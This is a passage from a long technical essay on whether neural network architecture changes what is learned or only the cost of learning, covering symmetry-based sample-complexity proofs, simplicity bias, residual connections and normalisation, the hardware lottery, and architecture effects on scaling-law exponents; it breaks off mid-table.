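In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) set out to prove that convolutional networks can learn from fewer examples than fully-connected ones. Fully-connected networks can represent any function that convolutional ones can, so the proof has to take training into account. Nobody can analyse the training of deep networks in much detail, so Li and colleagues used only one property of training, its symmetry.

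In their task, each input is a list of $2d$ numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The label is $+1$ if the first half of the list has a larger sum of squares than the second half, and $-1$ otherwise. A two-layer convolutional network can apply the same squaring operation to every entry and add up the squares within each half, so it only has to learn how to weigh the two totals. The number of examples this takes depends on the accuracy required but not on $d$.

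For fully connected networks, the argument runs as follows.

1. *Training is blind to rotations.* The network uses its input only through the product $W_1 x$, where $W_1$ holds the first layer's weights. Multiply every input by an orthogonal matrix $U$ (a rotation or reflection) and turn the weights to match, and the product stays the same, because $(W_1 U^\top)(Ux) = W_1 x$. Each gradient step turns in the same way, so the original and rotated networks stay matched throughout training. Random Gaussian starting weights have the same distribution before and after a rotation. A network trained on rotated data therefore treats rotated inputs just as the original network treats the original ones.
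2. *The inputs look the same after a rotation*, because they are normally distributed. A procedure that learns the original rule from $n$ examples must therefore also learn every rotated version of the rule from $n$ examples.
3. *There are very many rotated versions.* They include a family with one rule for each $d \times d$ orthogonal matrix, and such a matrix has $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters. The number of rules that clearly disagree with one another grows exponentially with $d^2$.
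4. *Each label carries at most one bit.* Picking out one rule from $M$ candidates takes about $\log_2 M$ labels, which here is on the order of $d^2$.

For a list with as many entries as a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values, $d$ is 1,536 and $d(d-1)/2$ is about 1.18 million. The theorem does not specify a constant factor, so this figure indicates how the requirement grows but does not predict how many examples a real network would need.

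Li and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a simple example. Each input has a single nonzero entry, either $+1$ or $-1$, in one of $d$ positions, and the label is that entry's sign. If rotating the training and test inputs together doesn't change the network's predictions, its prediction for a new input can depend only on that input's inner products with the training inputs (the sums of the products of matching entries). When the new input's nonzero entry is in a position that was always zero in training, these inner products are all zero for either sign, so the network can only guess. With fewer than $d/2$ training examples, at least half the positions are new, so the error is at least 1/4.

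The proof covers fully connected networks of any depth and width, provided that the first layer starts from independent Gaussian weights. It allows stochastic gradient descent (steps computed from small batches of examples) with or without momentum, any learning-rate schedule and a penalty on squared weights. It does not cover Adam or AdaGrad, which scale the step for each weight separately and so break the rotation symmetry. Training with these optimisers is still unaffected by reordering the inputs in the same way for every example, and Li and colleagues prove a smaller gap for them on a different task. Each example is a row of $d$ pixels, all black except for two white ones, which are either adjacent or have one pixel between them. Any learner unaffected by reordering needs at least $d/10$ examples to get its expected error down to 1/4. A convolutional network that fits its training data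 needs about nine to reach zero error with 99% probability, however long the row is.

Li and colleagues built these tasks to suit convolution, and in the main one the convolutional network adds up its squares over exactly the two halves in the question. They also trained real networks to say whether an image's first colour channel has a larger norm than its second. The convolutional networks consistently did better, both on random noise and on CIFAR-10 photographs. The gap therefore also appears outside the proof, though the question is still an artificial one for a photograph.

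The bound could fail to apply to a fully connected network whose starting weights favour some directions over others, because the first step of the proof assumes that they don't. Learned starting weights can favour some directions, so the results of Bencomo and colleagues are compatible with the theorem.

It is less clear which part of convolution helps. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) analyses tasks in which the label depends on a short pattern of consecutive inputs. On these tasks, a network with local connections but separate weights at every position has much the same guarantee as a convolutional one, so weight sharing adds little. Behboodi and Cesa (2024), in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, find that some forms of weight sharing that are not equivariant give guarantees similar to those of equivariant ones.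 Locality also helps generalisation in their analysis, though it somewhat reduces expressivity. Theory therefore supports built-in structure in general more firmly than equivariance in particular.

### What a symmetry saves

When a symmetry does hold, its benefit can be calculated exactly in small cases. If moving the bits of the three-bit inputs round in a circle never changes the label, the eight inputs fall into four groups: 000, 111, the three inputs with a single 1, and the three with two 1s. Only 16 of the 256 possible labellings give the same label to every input in a group. In the earlier example, the learner had already seen the label of 011, which now determines the label of 110. Only the label of 111 is still a guess, so the average accuracy on the two unseen inputs rises from 50% to 75%.

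There are three such shifts, counting the one that moves nothing, but the number of labels needed only halves, from eight to four, because shifting 000 or 111 leaves it unchanged. With ten bits, the 1,024 inputs fall into 108 groups, which cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of about 9.5, close to the ten possible shifts.

A similar pattern holds for kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with the training inputs through a fixed similarity function. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) proves that building in a symmetry always reduces the number of examples needed, and that with more data the reduction can approach a factor equal to the number of transformations in the symmetry group. Under the paper's assumptions, no method can do better asymptotically. *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel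 Regression* (Tahmasebi and Jegelka, 2023) finds that building in a finite group effectively multiplies the number of examples by the group's size. If quarter turns never change the correct answer, for example, building in that symmetry makes 1,000 images about as useful as 4,000. Continuous symmetries, such as rotation by any angle, also lower the effective dimension of the problem.

These theorems are about kernel methods, so they are only a guide to what trained networks do. They also assume that the symmetry holds, which is not always true. For example, a digit classifier that ignored half turns could not tell a 6 from a 9. Only experiments can show whether the savings still matter when a dataset is very large.

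### Structure with little or no training

If an architecture contains useful assumptions about images, their effect should be visible even when the network has no dataset to learn from. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2018) tested this in *Deep Image Prior*. They gave a convolutional network $f_\theta$ with random weights $\theta$ a fixed random input $z$, then adjusted the weights so that its output matched a single damaged picture $x_0$, minimising $\|f_\theta(z) - x_0\|^2$. The network eventually reproduces the damage too, but it fits the natural-looking content much sooner than the noise, so stopping early yields a cleaner picture. The same approach can fill in missing regions and sharpen low-resolution images.

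The network trains on no other image, so any general information it has about images must come from its structure, from how gradient descent adjusts it, and from when training stops. This is some of the most direct evidence that a convolutional architecture favours natural images. But the evidence comes from restoring images, and a preference for smooth, repetitive texture may help less with recognising what an image shows.

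Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, evolved networks without training their weights. Their program adds neurons and connections and changes activation functions. To score a design, it sets every connection to the same weight, tries several values for that weight, and averages the results. A design can score well only if its wiring solves the task almost regardless of the weight. The search found small networks that could swing up and balance a pole, control a simulated walker and drive a simulated car. With a well-chosen shared weight, another classified about 92% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with more than 99% for an ordinary convolutional network.

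The search was itself a form of learning. It tried many designs on the task, so it stored in the wiring what training would normally store in the weights. The experiment shows that wiring can hold much of a solution, but it is weaker evidence that learning needs any particular wiring, especially since Xie and colleagues had found that randomly wired networks do well once their weights are trained.

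### Real data are not random

Critics of the no-free-lunch argument reply that real problems resemble one another, so a single general bias could suit most of them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this case using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Almost all random labellings have close to the maximum complexity, so no program can compress them much. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of image and tabular datasets, and for most datasets the labels compressed far more than random labels could.

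Wolpert would not dispute that real problems are special, but he objects that this alone gives no reason to prefer one algorithm to another. An algorithm's biases must also match the way those problems are special, so the critics also need to show that networks are biased toward simple functions.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for this preference in untrained networks. Their network had seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 neurons each. There are $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) ways to label the 128 possible inputs, each a different function, and the network could represent almost all of them. If random weights produced every function with equal probability, the same one would practically never come up twice. The researchers drew up to $10^{10}$ random settings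 of the weights, and some functions came up repeatedly. By the formula fitted to their frequencies, the most common one made up around 1% of all draws. The frequent functions were all simple, as measured by how much a standard compression method shortened their lists of outputs.

A correlation of this kind doesn't show that the preference for simple functions causes good generalisation. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested that in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* by varying the preference. In networks whose activation function is tanh (an S-shaped curve), starting weights with a wider spread weaken the preference. They trained such networks on 64 of the 128 seven-bit inputs and tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker preference did significantly worse when the target function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complex. A learner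 that was equally likely to choose any of the $2^{64}$ functions fitting the training data did no better than chance, as in the three-bit example.

The preference for simple functions has to be extremely strong to help. Even in the weakened networks, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times more likely than the average function. But the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so unless the probability of each one falls about as fast, complex functions are together more likely than simple ones. In the networks that generalised well, the fall in probability nearly cancelled the growth in number.

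Goldblum and colleagues add evidence from larger models. They found that untrained GPT-2 language models were far more likely to produce simple repeating sequences than complex ones. They also turned rows of tabular data, such as records of airline delays, into small images with one pixel per column, and trained a convolutional network on them. The network generalised well even though convolution's assumptions about neighbouring pixels make no sense for such data. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that designers should use flexible models with a soft preference for simplicity and avoid hard constraints such as weight sharing.

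Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn think such explanations leave a gap. Classical theorems link generalisation to the simplicity of a whole set of functions, and they argue that no theorem links it to the simplicity of the one function that a network settles on. The guarantee that Goldblum and colleagues rely on shows why this matters. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a function $h$ chosen after seeing $n$ examples satisfies

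$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln (1/P(h)) + \ln (1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $P$ is a weighting of all the functions, fixed before seeing the data. Goldblum and colleagues give simple functions more weight, so those get the better guarantee. But the formula holds for any weighting, and one that favoured complicated functions would favour them in the guarantee as well. Whether a preference for simplicity helps therefore depends on the data, and the experiments have to carry that part of the argument.

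### What produces the preference for simple functions

*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) found that not every network prefers simple functions. If they all did, the reply above would seriously weaken the case for built-in structure, since any architecture would come with the bias it needed. The researchers gave networks of many designs random weights, plotted the resulting functions and measured their complexity, for example by how much rapid variation they contained.

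Networks that used ReLU, the activation function $\max(0, t)$, almost always produced simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply as depth or weight size increased. Residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales the values inside a layer) pushed networks towards simple functions, while multiplying internal signals together, as gates and attention do, pushed networks towards complex ones. Width made no difference. Changing the activation function in an untrained GPT-2 affected the complexity of its output in much the same way.

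Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between slow and rapid variation. Gradient descent can train it, but they report that it is practically useless. The argument from simplicity is therefore evidence against the idea that each problem needs its own architecture, but it does not show that architecture is unimportant, because the general-purpose bias comes largely from parts that designers chose and presumably kept because they worked.

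A strong preference for simplicity can also lead a network to the wrong solution. In another experiment, the label depended on the remainder after dividing a sum of integers by one of three divisors. With smaller divisors, the label flipped more often as the sum grew. A ReLU network could fit the training examples for all three divisors but generalised only with the largest. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions after the researchers adjusted the scale of the inputs to those functions. When the training images showed a digit next to a coloured band and either could be used to predict the label, the networks with the strongest preference for simplicity relied on the colour.

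Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, then learned the activation function from data. An inner loop repeatedly trained new networks with the function, while an outer loop adjusted its shape to improve accuracy on held-out examples. On four standard image classification datasets, the learned functions brought little or no gain, and those that started from ReLU ended up close to GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use. When the same networks had to output the class as a number, which calls for the network to compute a more irregular function, the learned activations clearly helped.

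Learned activation functions also helped on tabular data. Across 16 datasets, ordinary fully connected networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. These networks were small, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to large ones. Still, the result limits what we can conclude from the earlier experiment with convolutional networks on tables. Those networks generalised well on data they were never designed for, but that doesn't mean they matched the best method for that data.

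## The case that structure sets the cost of learning, not what is learned

After pretraining on millions of extra images, the fully connected network that Bachmann and colleagues built was about as accurate on CIFAR-10 as a standard convolutional one. People who take a middle view of architecture think this is the normal case. In their view, many designs could end up computing roughly the same function, but some need far more data, computing power or specialised hardware to get there. A good design removes whatever drives up these requirements. They accept that every learner needs an inductive bias, but they don't think the bias has to rule out any function.

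### Preferences that data can overrule

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues for soft inductive biases, which favour some solutions over others without ruling any out. It contrasts them with restriction biases such as convolution. A convolution applies the same filters across the whole image, so whatever its weights, it can't detect one pattern only on the left and a different one only on the right.

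His running example is a polynomial, $f(x) = \sum_{j=0}^{J} w_j x^j$, fitted by minimising

$$\text{misfit to the data} + \sum_{j=0}^{J} \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

If $\gamma = 2$, a coefficient of 1 on the term $x$ adds 2 to the total, but the same coefficient on $x^{15}$ adds 32,768. So when the data lie on a straight line, the fit with the lowest total is a straight line, even though the polynomial could wiggle through the same points. When the data clearly curve, the misfit of a straight line outweighs the penalty, and the fit uses the higher terms. Each new data point adds to the misfit while the penalty stays the same, so enough data can outweigh the preference for lower terms. Wilson fitted three target functions with training sets of various sizes. The penalised 15th-degree polynomial did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial every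 time.

Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, softened convolution in a similar way. Each layer of their network adds together a convolution and a fully connected layer, and training penalises the fully connected part more. The network can still represent anything a fully connected one can. On CIFAR-10, a fully connected network got 37.6% of images wrong, the soft version 12.6% and a convolutional network 12.0%. The researchers also reshaped four small tables of numerical data into images, where convolution's assumptions make no sense. The soft version had a lower average error than the convolutional network on all four, though results varied a lot between trials. Favouring convolution without requiring it therefore gave nearly all of its benefit on photographs and did less harm where convolution was the wrong choice.

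The soft version takes a lot of memory and computation, however, because every layer has all the fully connected weights as well as the convolution. In the earlier example of a single image layer, this would add 201 million weights to the convolution's 1,728.

Networks can also learn a symmetry that nobody built in. Wilson cites measurements in which trained vision transformers were more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks, which lose some of their equivariance when they reduce an image's resolution. But a learned symmetry may be only approximate. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares a network that has rotational symmetry built in with an unrestricted one. Training on rotated examples closed the gap in task score, but the unrestricted network never became exactly symmetric, so two networks can get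 the same score without having learned quite the same function. When the training rotations covered only part of the range, increasing the scale closed neither the gap in score nor the gap in symmetry.

### Why a network can fail to learn what it can represent

Training corrects the early layers of a network by passing an error signal backwards through all the later ones. If each of 100 layers multiplies the signal by 0.9, the first layer receives only $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, of the original and barely learns. If each layer multiplies it by 1.1 instead, the signal grows about 14,000-fold and training is likely to diverge. The values passing forwards can shrink or grow exponentially too.

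One remedy is to choose starting weights that keep the factor very close to 1. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, worked out which random starting weights do this for convolutional networks, and used them to train plain networks of 10,000 layers. The choice of weights affected accuracy as well as training speed. With an earlier version of their method, very deep networks fitted the training images perfectly but did worse on new ones, probably because only spatially uniform signals passed through so many layers. A second version, which preserved spatial detail, fixed this.

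The usual remedy is to change the architecture. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) began with a problem in plain networks, where each layer feeds only the next. A deep plain network can always match a shallower one by copying its layers and having the extra layers pass their input on unchanged. Yet on CIFAR-10, a 56-layer plain network had a higher error than a 20-layer one even on the training images, so training had failed to find weights at least as good as the shallower network's.

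Their solution was the residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output, $x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l)$. A block now passes its input on unchanged if $F$ is zero, which is easy to learn. If each $F$ changes the signal by at most 1%, 100 blocks can multiply it by at most $1.01^{100}$, or about 2.7. On ImageNet, residual connections made almost no difference at 18 layers (27.9% error with or without them). At 34 layers they lowered the error from 28.5% to 25.0% without adding any weights. He, Zhang and colleagues doubted that vanishing signals explained the plain network's higher error, since its gradients had healthy sizes, and suspected extremely slow convergence instead.

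Residual connections alone don't keep the signal stable. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, showed that with standard starting weights, $F(x)$ has about the same variance as $x$. Each block therefore doubles the variance, which reaches $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$, after 100 blocks. Batch normalisation, which rescales each feature to a standard size across a batch of examples, holds the variance of each $F$ near 1. The total variance then grows by only about 1 per block, and the hundredth block contributes about 1% of it. Most blocks in a deep network therefore start out close to copying their input.

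If this is why normalisation helps, scaling down $F$ should work too. De and Smith tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with networks of $d$ residual blocks. "Failed" means accuracy did not improve at any learning rate they tried.

| Design | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| No normalisation | 93.0% | failed | failed |
| No normalisation, $x + F(x)$ divided by $\sqrt{2}$ | 92.4% | 88.9% | failed |
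| No normalisation, $F(x)$ initially multiplied by $1/\sqrt{d}$ | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |

Dividing the sum of a block's input and $F$ by $\sqrt{2}$ keeps the variance constant, but $F$ still supplies half of every block's output and deep networks still fail to train, so a stable signal size is not enough. Starting each block close to a copy of its input works nearly as well as normalisation and needs only one extra number per block.

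The most direct evidence for the middle view comes from *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (He, Martens and colleagues, 2023). Without residual connections, repeated attention averages the tokens' vectors until they all point the same way and the network can no longer tell the tokens apart. The researchers prevented this with specially designed starting weights and attention patterns. Deep transformers with neither residual connections nor normalisation then matched the training loss of standard ones, but took about five times as many training steps. With residual connections but no normalisation, they trained at the standard speed. At the sizes tested, these two components mostly affected how much training the networks needed.

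The remedies also have limits. In most current transformers, the residual stream (the running sum to which every block adds its output) keeps growing with depth, so later blocks change it less and less. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) call this the "curse of depth" in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. The small contributions that make a deep network trainable can also leave its last layers with little effect.

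Changing the residual stream can also make signals explode again. Hyper-connections replace it with several parallel streams, which a learned matrix mixes at every layer. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, a paper from DeepSeek, found that hyper-connections lowered the loss by 0.027 in a preliminary test. But in a model with 27 billion parameters, the mixing matrices together amplified signals by up to about 3,000 times, and the loss jumped about 12,000 steps into training. They fixed this by requiring every matrix to have non-negative entries, with each row and column summing to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and multiplying many such matrices together gives another matrix of the same kind. With four streams, this added 6.7% to training time. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a later language model that uses this design, describes amplification in the step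 that writes each layer's output back to the streams. The model's developers had to rescale that step as well.

### Architecture research as removing bottlenecks

Millidge (2026), in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling*, builds a general account on cases like these. He argues that the main purpose of architecture research is to remove the bottlenecks that stop networks from scaling further, or at least to push them back. Small improvements in loss at a fixed size and budget matter less. Together with his companion post, *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), the argument runs roughly as follows:

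1. In theory almost any architecture would do, but in practice the options are far narrower.
2. Loss falls smoothly with compute only when nothing gets in the way. The training objective, data, architecture, optimiser and computing infrastructure all have to work well enough.
3. Bottlenecks start as small inefficiencies and compound with scale, until adding compute brings almost no progress.
4. The most important changes are therefore those that let people keep using more compute, even if they do little for a small model.

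Millidge's best example of the last point is query-key normalisation. For attention to focus sharply on a few tokens, the query and key vectors have to grow longer, and the exponential in the attention formula magnifies the differences between the tokens' scores. In large models, the resulting values can exceed what low-precision arithmetic can handle and make training unstable. Query-key normalisation prevents this by rescaling the queries and keys. According to Millidge, it hardly affects the loss of a small model but is vital for a large one. If he is right, surveys like those of Narang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, which tested models of no more than 3 billion parameters, would miss much of the value of such a change.

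Other designs reduce how much data a model must fetch from memory. To produce each new token, a language model rereads the key-value cache, its stored keys and values for all earlier tokens. Current chips can do arithmetic much faster than they can fetch this data. Grouped-query attention shrinks the cache by letting several queries share the same keys and values. Millidge credits it and related designs with extending usable text lengths from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands. A mixture of experts instead reduces computation by using only some of its weights for each token. Millidge estimates that the largest such models have about 10 trillion parameters, compared with hundreds of billions for models that use all their weights.

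On this account, Sutton's "bitter lesson" still leaves plenty of work for people who design architectures. If computing power keeps getting cheaper, the methods that matter most are the ones that let researchers use more of it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, attribute most of the measured efficiency gains to better data, but they also think that work on models contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable.

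Millidge presents much of this as practitioners' intuition, and the posts contain no experiments. The work on signal propagation supports him well on depth. His broader claim is harder to test, because one can describe almost any successful change afterwards as removing a bottleneck. He accepts that some architecture research is trial and error, and mentions SwiGLU, one of the few changes that helped in the 2021 survey.

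### The hardware lottery

The resources needed for learning also depend on the hardware. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives that name to cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is deep learning. By 1989, researchers had the main ingredients, including convolutional networks trained by backpropagation (the standard way of computing weight corrections), but the general-purpose processors of the time were badly suited to multiplying large matrices. Progress came after researchers repurposed graphics processors (GPUs), which were designed for video games and animation. In 2012, a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

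The lottery can also work against newer designs. Capsule networks are an image-recognition architecture meant to handle rotated objects better than convolution does. Hooker reports that they run reasonably well on general-purpose processors but very poorly on chips optimised for matrix multiplication. A new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so chip makers design for models that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware optimised for transformers could lock in that family in the same way. Hooker admits that it is hard to know how any idea would have done on different hardware. Her examples show that chips influence which designs succeed, but not that chips are holding back a better design than the transformer.

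The chip can determine which of two architectures is more efficient. Millidge notes that on GPUs like Nvidia's, the capacity to move data is the scarcest resource, followed by arithmetic and then storage. The order is reversed on chips from Groq and Cerebras, which have faster memory but less of it. A mixture of experts stores more weights to reduce arithmetic and data movement, which is a good choice on GPUs but probably a worse one on Groq and Cerebras chips.

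### Objections from both sides

People who think learning needs built-in structure can reply that a large enough difference in the data or training a network needs is a difference in what it can learn at all. Li, Zhang and Arora's theorem implies that, ignoring an unknown constant factor, a fully connected network would need about $d(d-1)/2$ labelled examples to learn their task, where $d$ is half the number of input values. A one-megapixel colour photograph has 3 million values, so $d$ is 1.5 million and the network would need about 1.1 trillion examples. Nobody could collect that many, while the convolutional network would need no more than it does for a small image. The thousand-layer networks that failed at every learning rate are a similar example for training. It seems misleading to describe these differences as only a matter of how much data or training is needed, though that description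 does fit a fivefold increase in training steps, which someone could actually run.

If architectures differ only in how much compute they need, a larger budget shrinks the gap in loss between them. People who think structure is close to arbitrary can also object that enough compute should eventually erase the difference, and they are partly right. Suppose one design always needs five times as much compute as another to reach the same loss. By the corrected scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues, its loss would be about 0.24 higher if both designs had the budget of a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, and about 0.10 higher if both had a hundred times that budget. But the worse design would still need five times the compute to catch up, which would take far more money at the larger budget.

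The objection also depends on the compute ratio staying fixed as models grow. Millidge expects bottlenecks to get worse with scale, and Chen and colleagues report that some architectural changes improve the scaling exponent. If so, the ratio would grow with more compute.

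## Does architecture change how fast error falls with compute?

Researchers disagree about whether architecture can change the exponents of a scaling law or only its coefficients.

### What each kind of change is worth

Suppose that each family of models divides its compute between parameters and data in the best way at every budget. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues then reduces to

$$L - E = k\,C^{-\gamma}$$

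where $C$ is the training compute, $k$ is a coefficient and $\gamma$ is the compute exponent. The left side, the part of the loss above the floor $E$, is called the reducible loss.

When $\gamma$ is 0.05, doubling the compute lowers the reducible loss by only 3.4%, so lowering it by 10% takes about three doublings. The baseline therefore needs $(1/0.9)^{1/0.05}$, or 8.2, times as much compute to match a design with a 10% lower $k$, and this multiplier is the same at every budget. It falls to 2.9 if $\gamma$ is 0.1, and to 1.9 if $\gamma$ is 1/6.

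Suppose a new design raises $\gamma$ from 0.05 to 0.055, and its error curve crosses the baseline's at some compute budget. The two designs have equal error at that budget, and the new one does worse at smaller budgets. When the new design uses $s$ times the crossing budget, the baseline needs $s^{1.1}$ times the crossing budget to match its error, so the new design reduces the compute needed by a factor of $s^{0.1}$. That factor is about 1.6 at 100 times the crossing budget and about 4 at a million times.

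Small experiments can miss such a change. At 100 times the crossing budget, the steeper design's reducible loss is only 2.3% lower than the baseline's, a gap that imperfect tuning could produce or hide.

### Why the exponents might be fixed

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that current language models all share the same exponents, and that architecture and data affect only the coefficients. They trace the reducible loss to three sources, each with its own mechanism:

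- *Unfinished training.* A language model's last step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities using an exponential. In much of the text the next token is nearly certain, and as the model's probabilities approach that certainty, the error signal that drives training fades. Liu and Gore argue that this part of the loss falls as $\tau^{-1/3}$, where $\tau$ is training time measured by adding up the learning rates of all the steps.
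- *Limited width.* A model represents many more features of text than it has dimensions, so the vectors for different features overlap and interfere with one another. In $m$ dimensions, the average squared overlap between random directions is $1/m$, and this part of the loss falls in the same way.
- *Limited depth.* Most layers seem to make similar small corrections to the same running estimate. Averaging $\ell$ independent estimates reduces the squared error in proportion to $1/\ell$. If the layers instead followed a smooth path in ever finer steps, the loss would fall as $\ell^{-3}$, but measurements on trained models favour averaging.

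Adding the three parts to a floor $L_0$ gives

$$L = L_0 + \frac{c_\tau}{\tau^{1/3}} + \frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell}$$

Since $N$ is roughly proportional to $m^2 \ell$, the best $m$ and $\ell$ both grow as $N^{1/3}$, and the loss from limited size falls as $N^{-1/3}$. If every step uses new text, training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens $D$, so the loss from limited training falls as $D^{-1/3}$. If $N$ and $D$ both grow as $C^{1/2}$, the reducible loss falls as $C^{-1/6}$.

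Liu and Gore compared the formula with published results, including those for Pythia, a set of eight transformers with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. When they let the time exponent vary for four of these models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The Pythia evidence on width and depth is much weaker, because they fitted three unknowns to six models. The training runs of Hoffmann and colleagues give better support, because both exponents in the corrected fit are close to one third.

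However, Liu and Gore fitted only standard transformers. Their results make the mechanisms plausible for that family, but don't show that other architectures share the exponents. They call their view a hypothesis that needs more testing. They predict that mixtures of experts and looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, will change only the coefficients as long as the three mechanisms still apply.

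The formula also explains why the shape of a transformer has so little effect. In the fit to Hoffmann and colleagues' models, the best width is about 64 times the depth. Liu and Gore estimate that any width-to-depth ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5% above its value at the best ratio. Still, with an exponent of 1/6, offsetting a 5% increase takes about a third more compute.

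### A hybrid with a lower data coefficient

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a much bigger change than a different ratio of width to depth. They started from Olmo 3 7B, an open transformer from the Allen Institute for AI in which three of every four layers attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. They replaced those three with recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers and kept full attention in the fourth. They adjusted the layer sizes to give the hybrid 7.0 billion parameters, compared with the transformer's 6.8 billion, and trained it on about 6 trillion tokens with nearly the same settings as the transformer.

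The hybrid matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with 49% fewer. Each token takes about the same amount of computation in both models, so the compute multiplier was about 1.5 on loss and 2 on MMLU. At the end of pretraining, the hybrid scored higher on science questions (67.4 against 64.0) but lower on code (17.1 against 19.6). After a further stage of training on selected data, it led in all five main groups of tests and on two of four held-out benchmarks, and was nearly tied on the other two.

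Results at one model size can't separate an architecture's effect on a scaling law's coefficient from its effect on the exponent, so Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent networks. They trained each architecture at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with five amounts of data per size, from half to eight times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. They used the same data and optimiser settings for all three architectures and fitted a scaling law to each one's 35 results.

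| Architecture | Parameter exponent $a$ | Data exponent $b$ | Data coefficient $B$ with both exponents fixed at 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.252 | 0.213 | 94.9 (95% interval 88.7 to 102.0) |
| Hybrid | 0.226 | 0.219 | 83.7 (95% interval 80.2 to 87.1) |
| Purely recurrent | 0.183 | 0.227 | – |

When the researchers let all the quantities vary, the exponents were statistically indistinguishable. They then fixed both exponents at 0.22, which narrowed the uncertainty. The parameter coefficients hardly differed (70.1 against 71.8), but the hybrid's data coefficient was clearly lower (83.7 against 94.9). At an exponent of 0.22, this 12% reduction has the same effect as using $(94.9/83.7)^{1/0.22}$, or about 1.8, times as much data if nothing else changes.

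This is good evidence that the hybrid learns more from each token, but weaker evidence that the exponents are equal. The second fit assumes equal exponents, so it can't show that they are equal. In the first fit, the intervals were so wide that estimates of 0.183 and 0.252 did not count as different, and a real difference of 5% or 10% would have gone unnoticed. The data exponents are also well below the one third that Liu and Gore predict, so even if the hybrid and the transformer share an exponent, it may not be the predicted one.

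Merrill and colleagues project that the hybrid's data savings grow with scale, from 1.3 times less data at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times less at 70 billion, and that its compute savings grow too. The growth in compute savings must come from the hybrid's lower estimated floor, because its compute exponent $ab/(a+b)$ in their first fit is slightly worse than the transformer's (0.111 against 0.115). However, the data did not establish that the floors differ. At $10^{22}$ operations, the projected losses are 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, with a 95% interval for the difference that runs from 0.14 in the hybrid's favour to 0.06 against it.

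The forecasts were close to the results from finished models. They were off by 0.28% for both 7-billion-parameter models. For a 32-billion-parameter transformer, the forecast was 0.03 too high, about the size of the gap in final loss between the two smaller models. The theory Merrill and colleagues propose, which links the hybrid's efficiency to tasks that neither type of layer can handle alone, also predicts a change in coefficients and not in exponents.

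### Evidence that a change of family changes the exponent

Some earlier work supports the opposite view. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues compared several families of language models in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022). According to Wang's *Coupled Scaling* (2026), the curves depended on the architecture, and the designs changed rank under matched pretraining. Two curves with the same floor and exponent can never cross, so the changes of rank suggest that designs can differ in floor or exponent as well as in coefficient. But other studies found stable exponents. For example, Bansal and colleagues reported in 2022 that several changes to translation models, including changes of architecture, left the data exponent about the same.

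Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared LSTMs with transformers on web text. They searched for the best learning rate at 11 sizes of each family and trained every model on 40 tokens per parameter. They then subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the best loss at each compute budget and fitted a curve to the results.

| Family | Compute exponent |
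|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |
| Transformer with 2017-style components | 0.089 |
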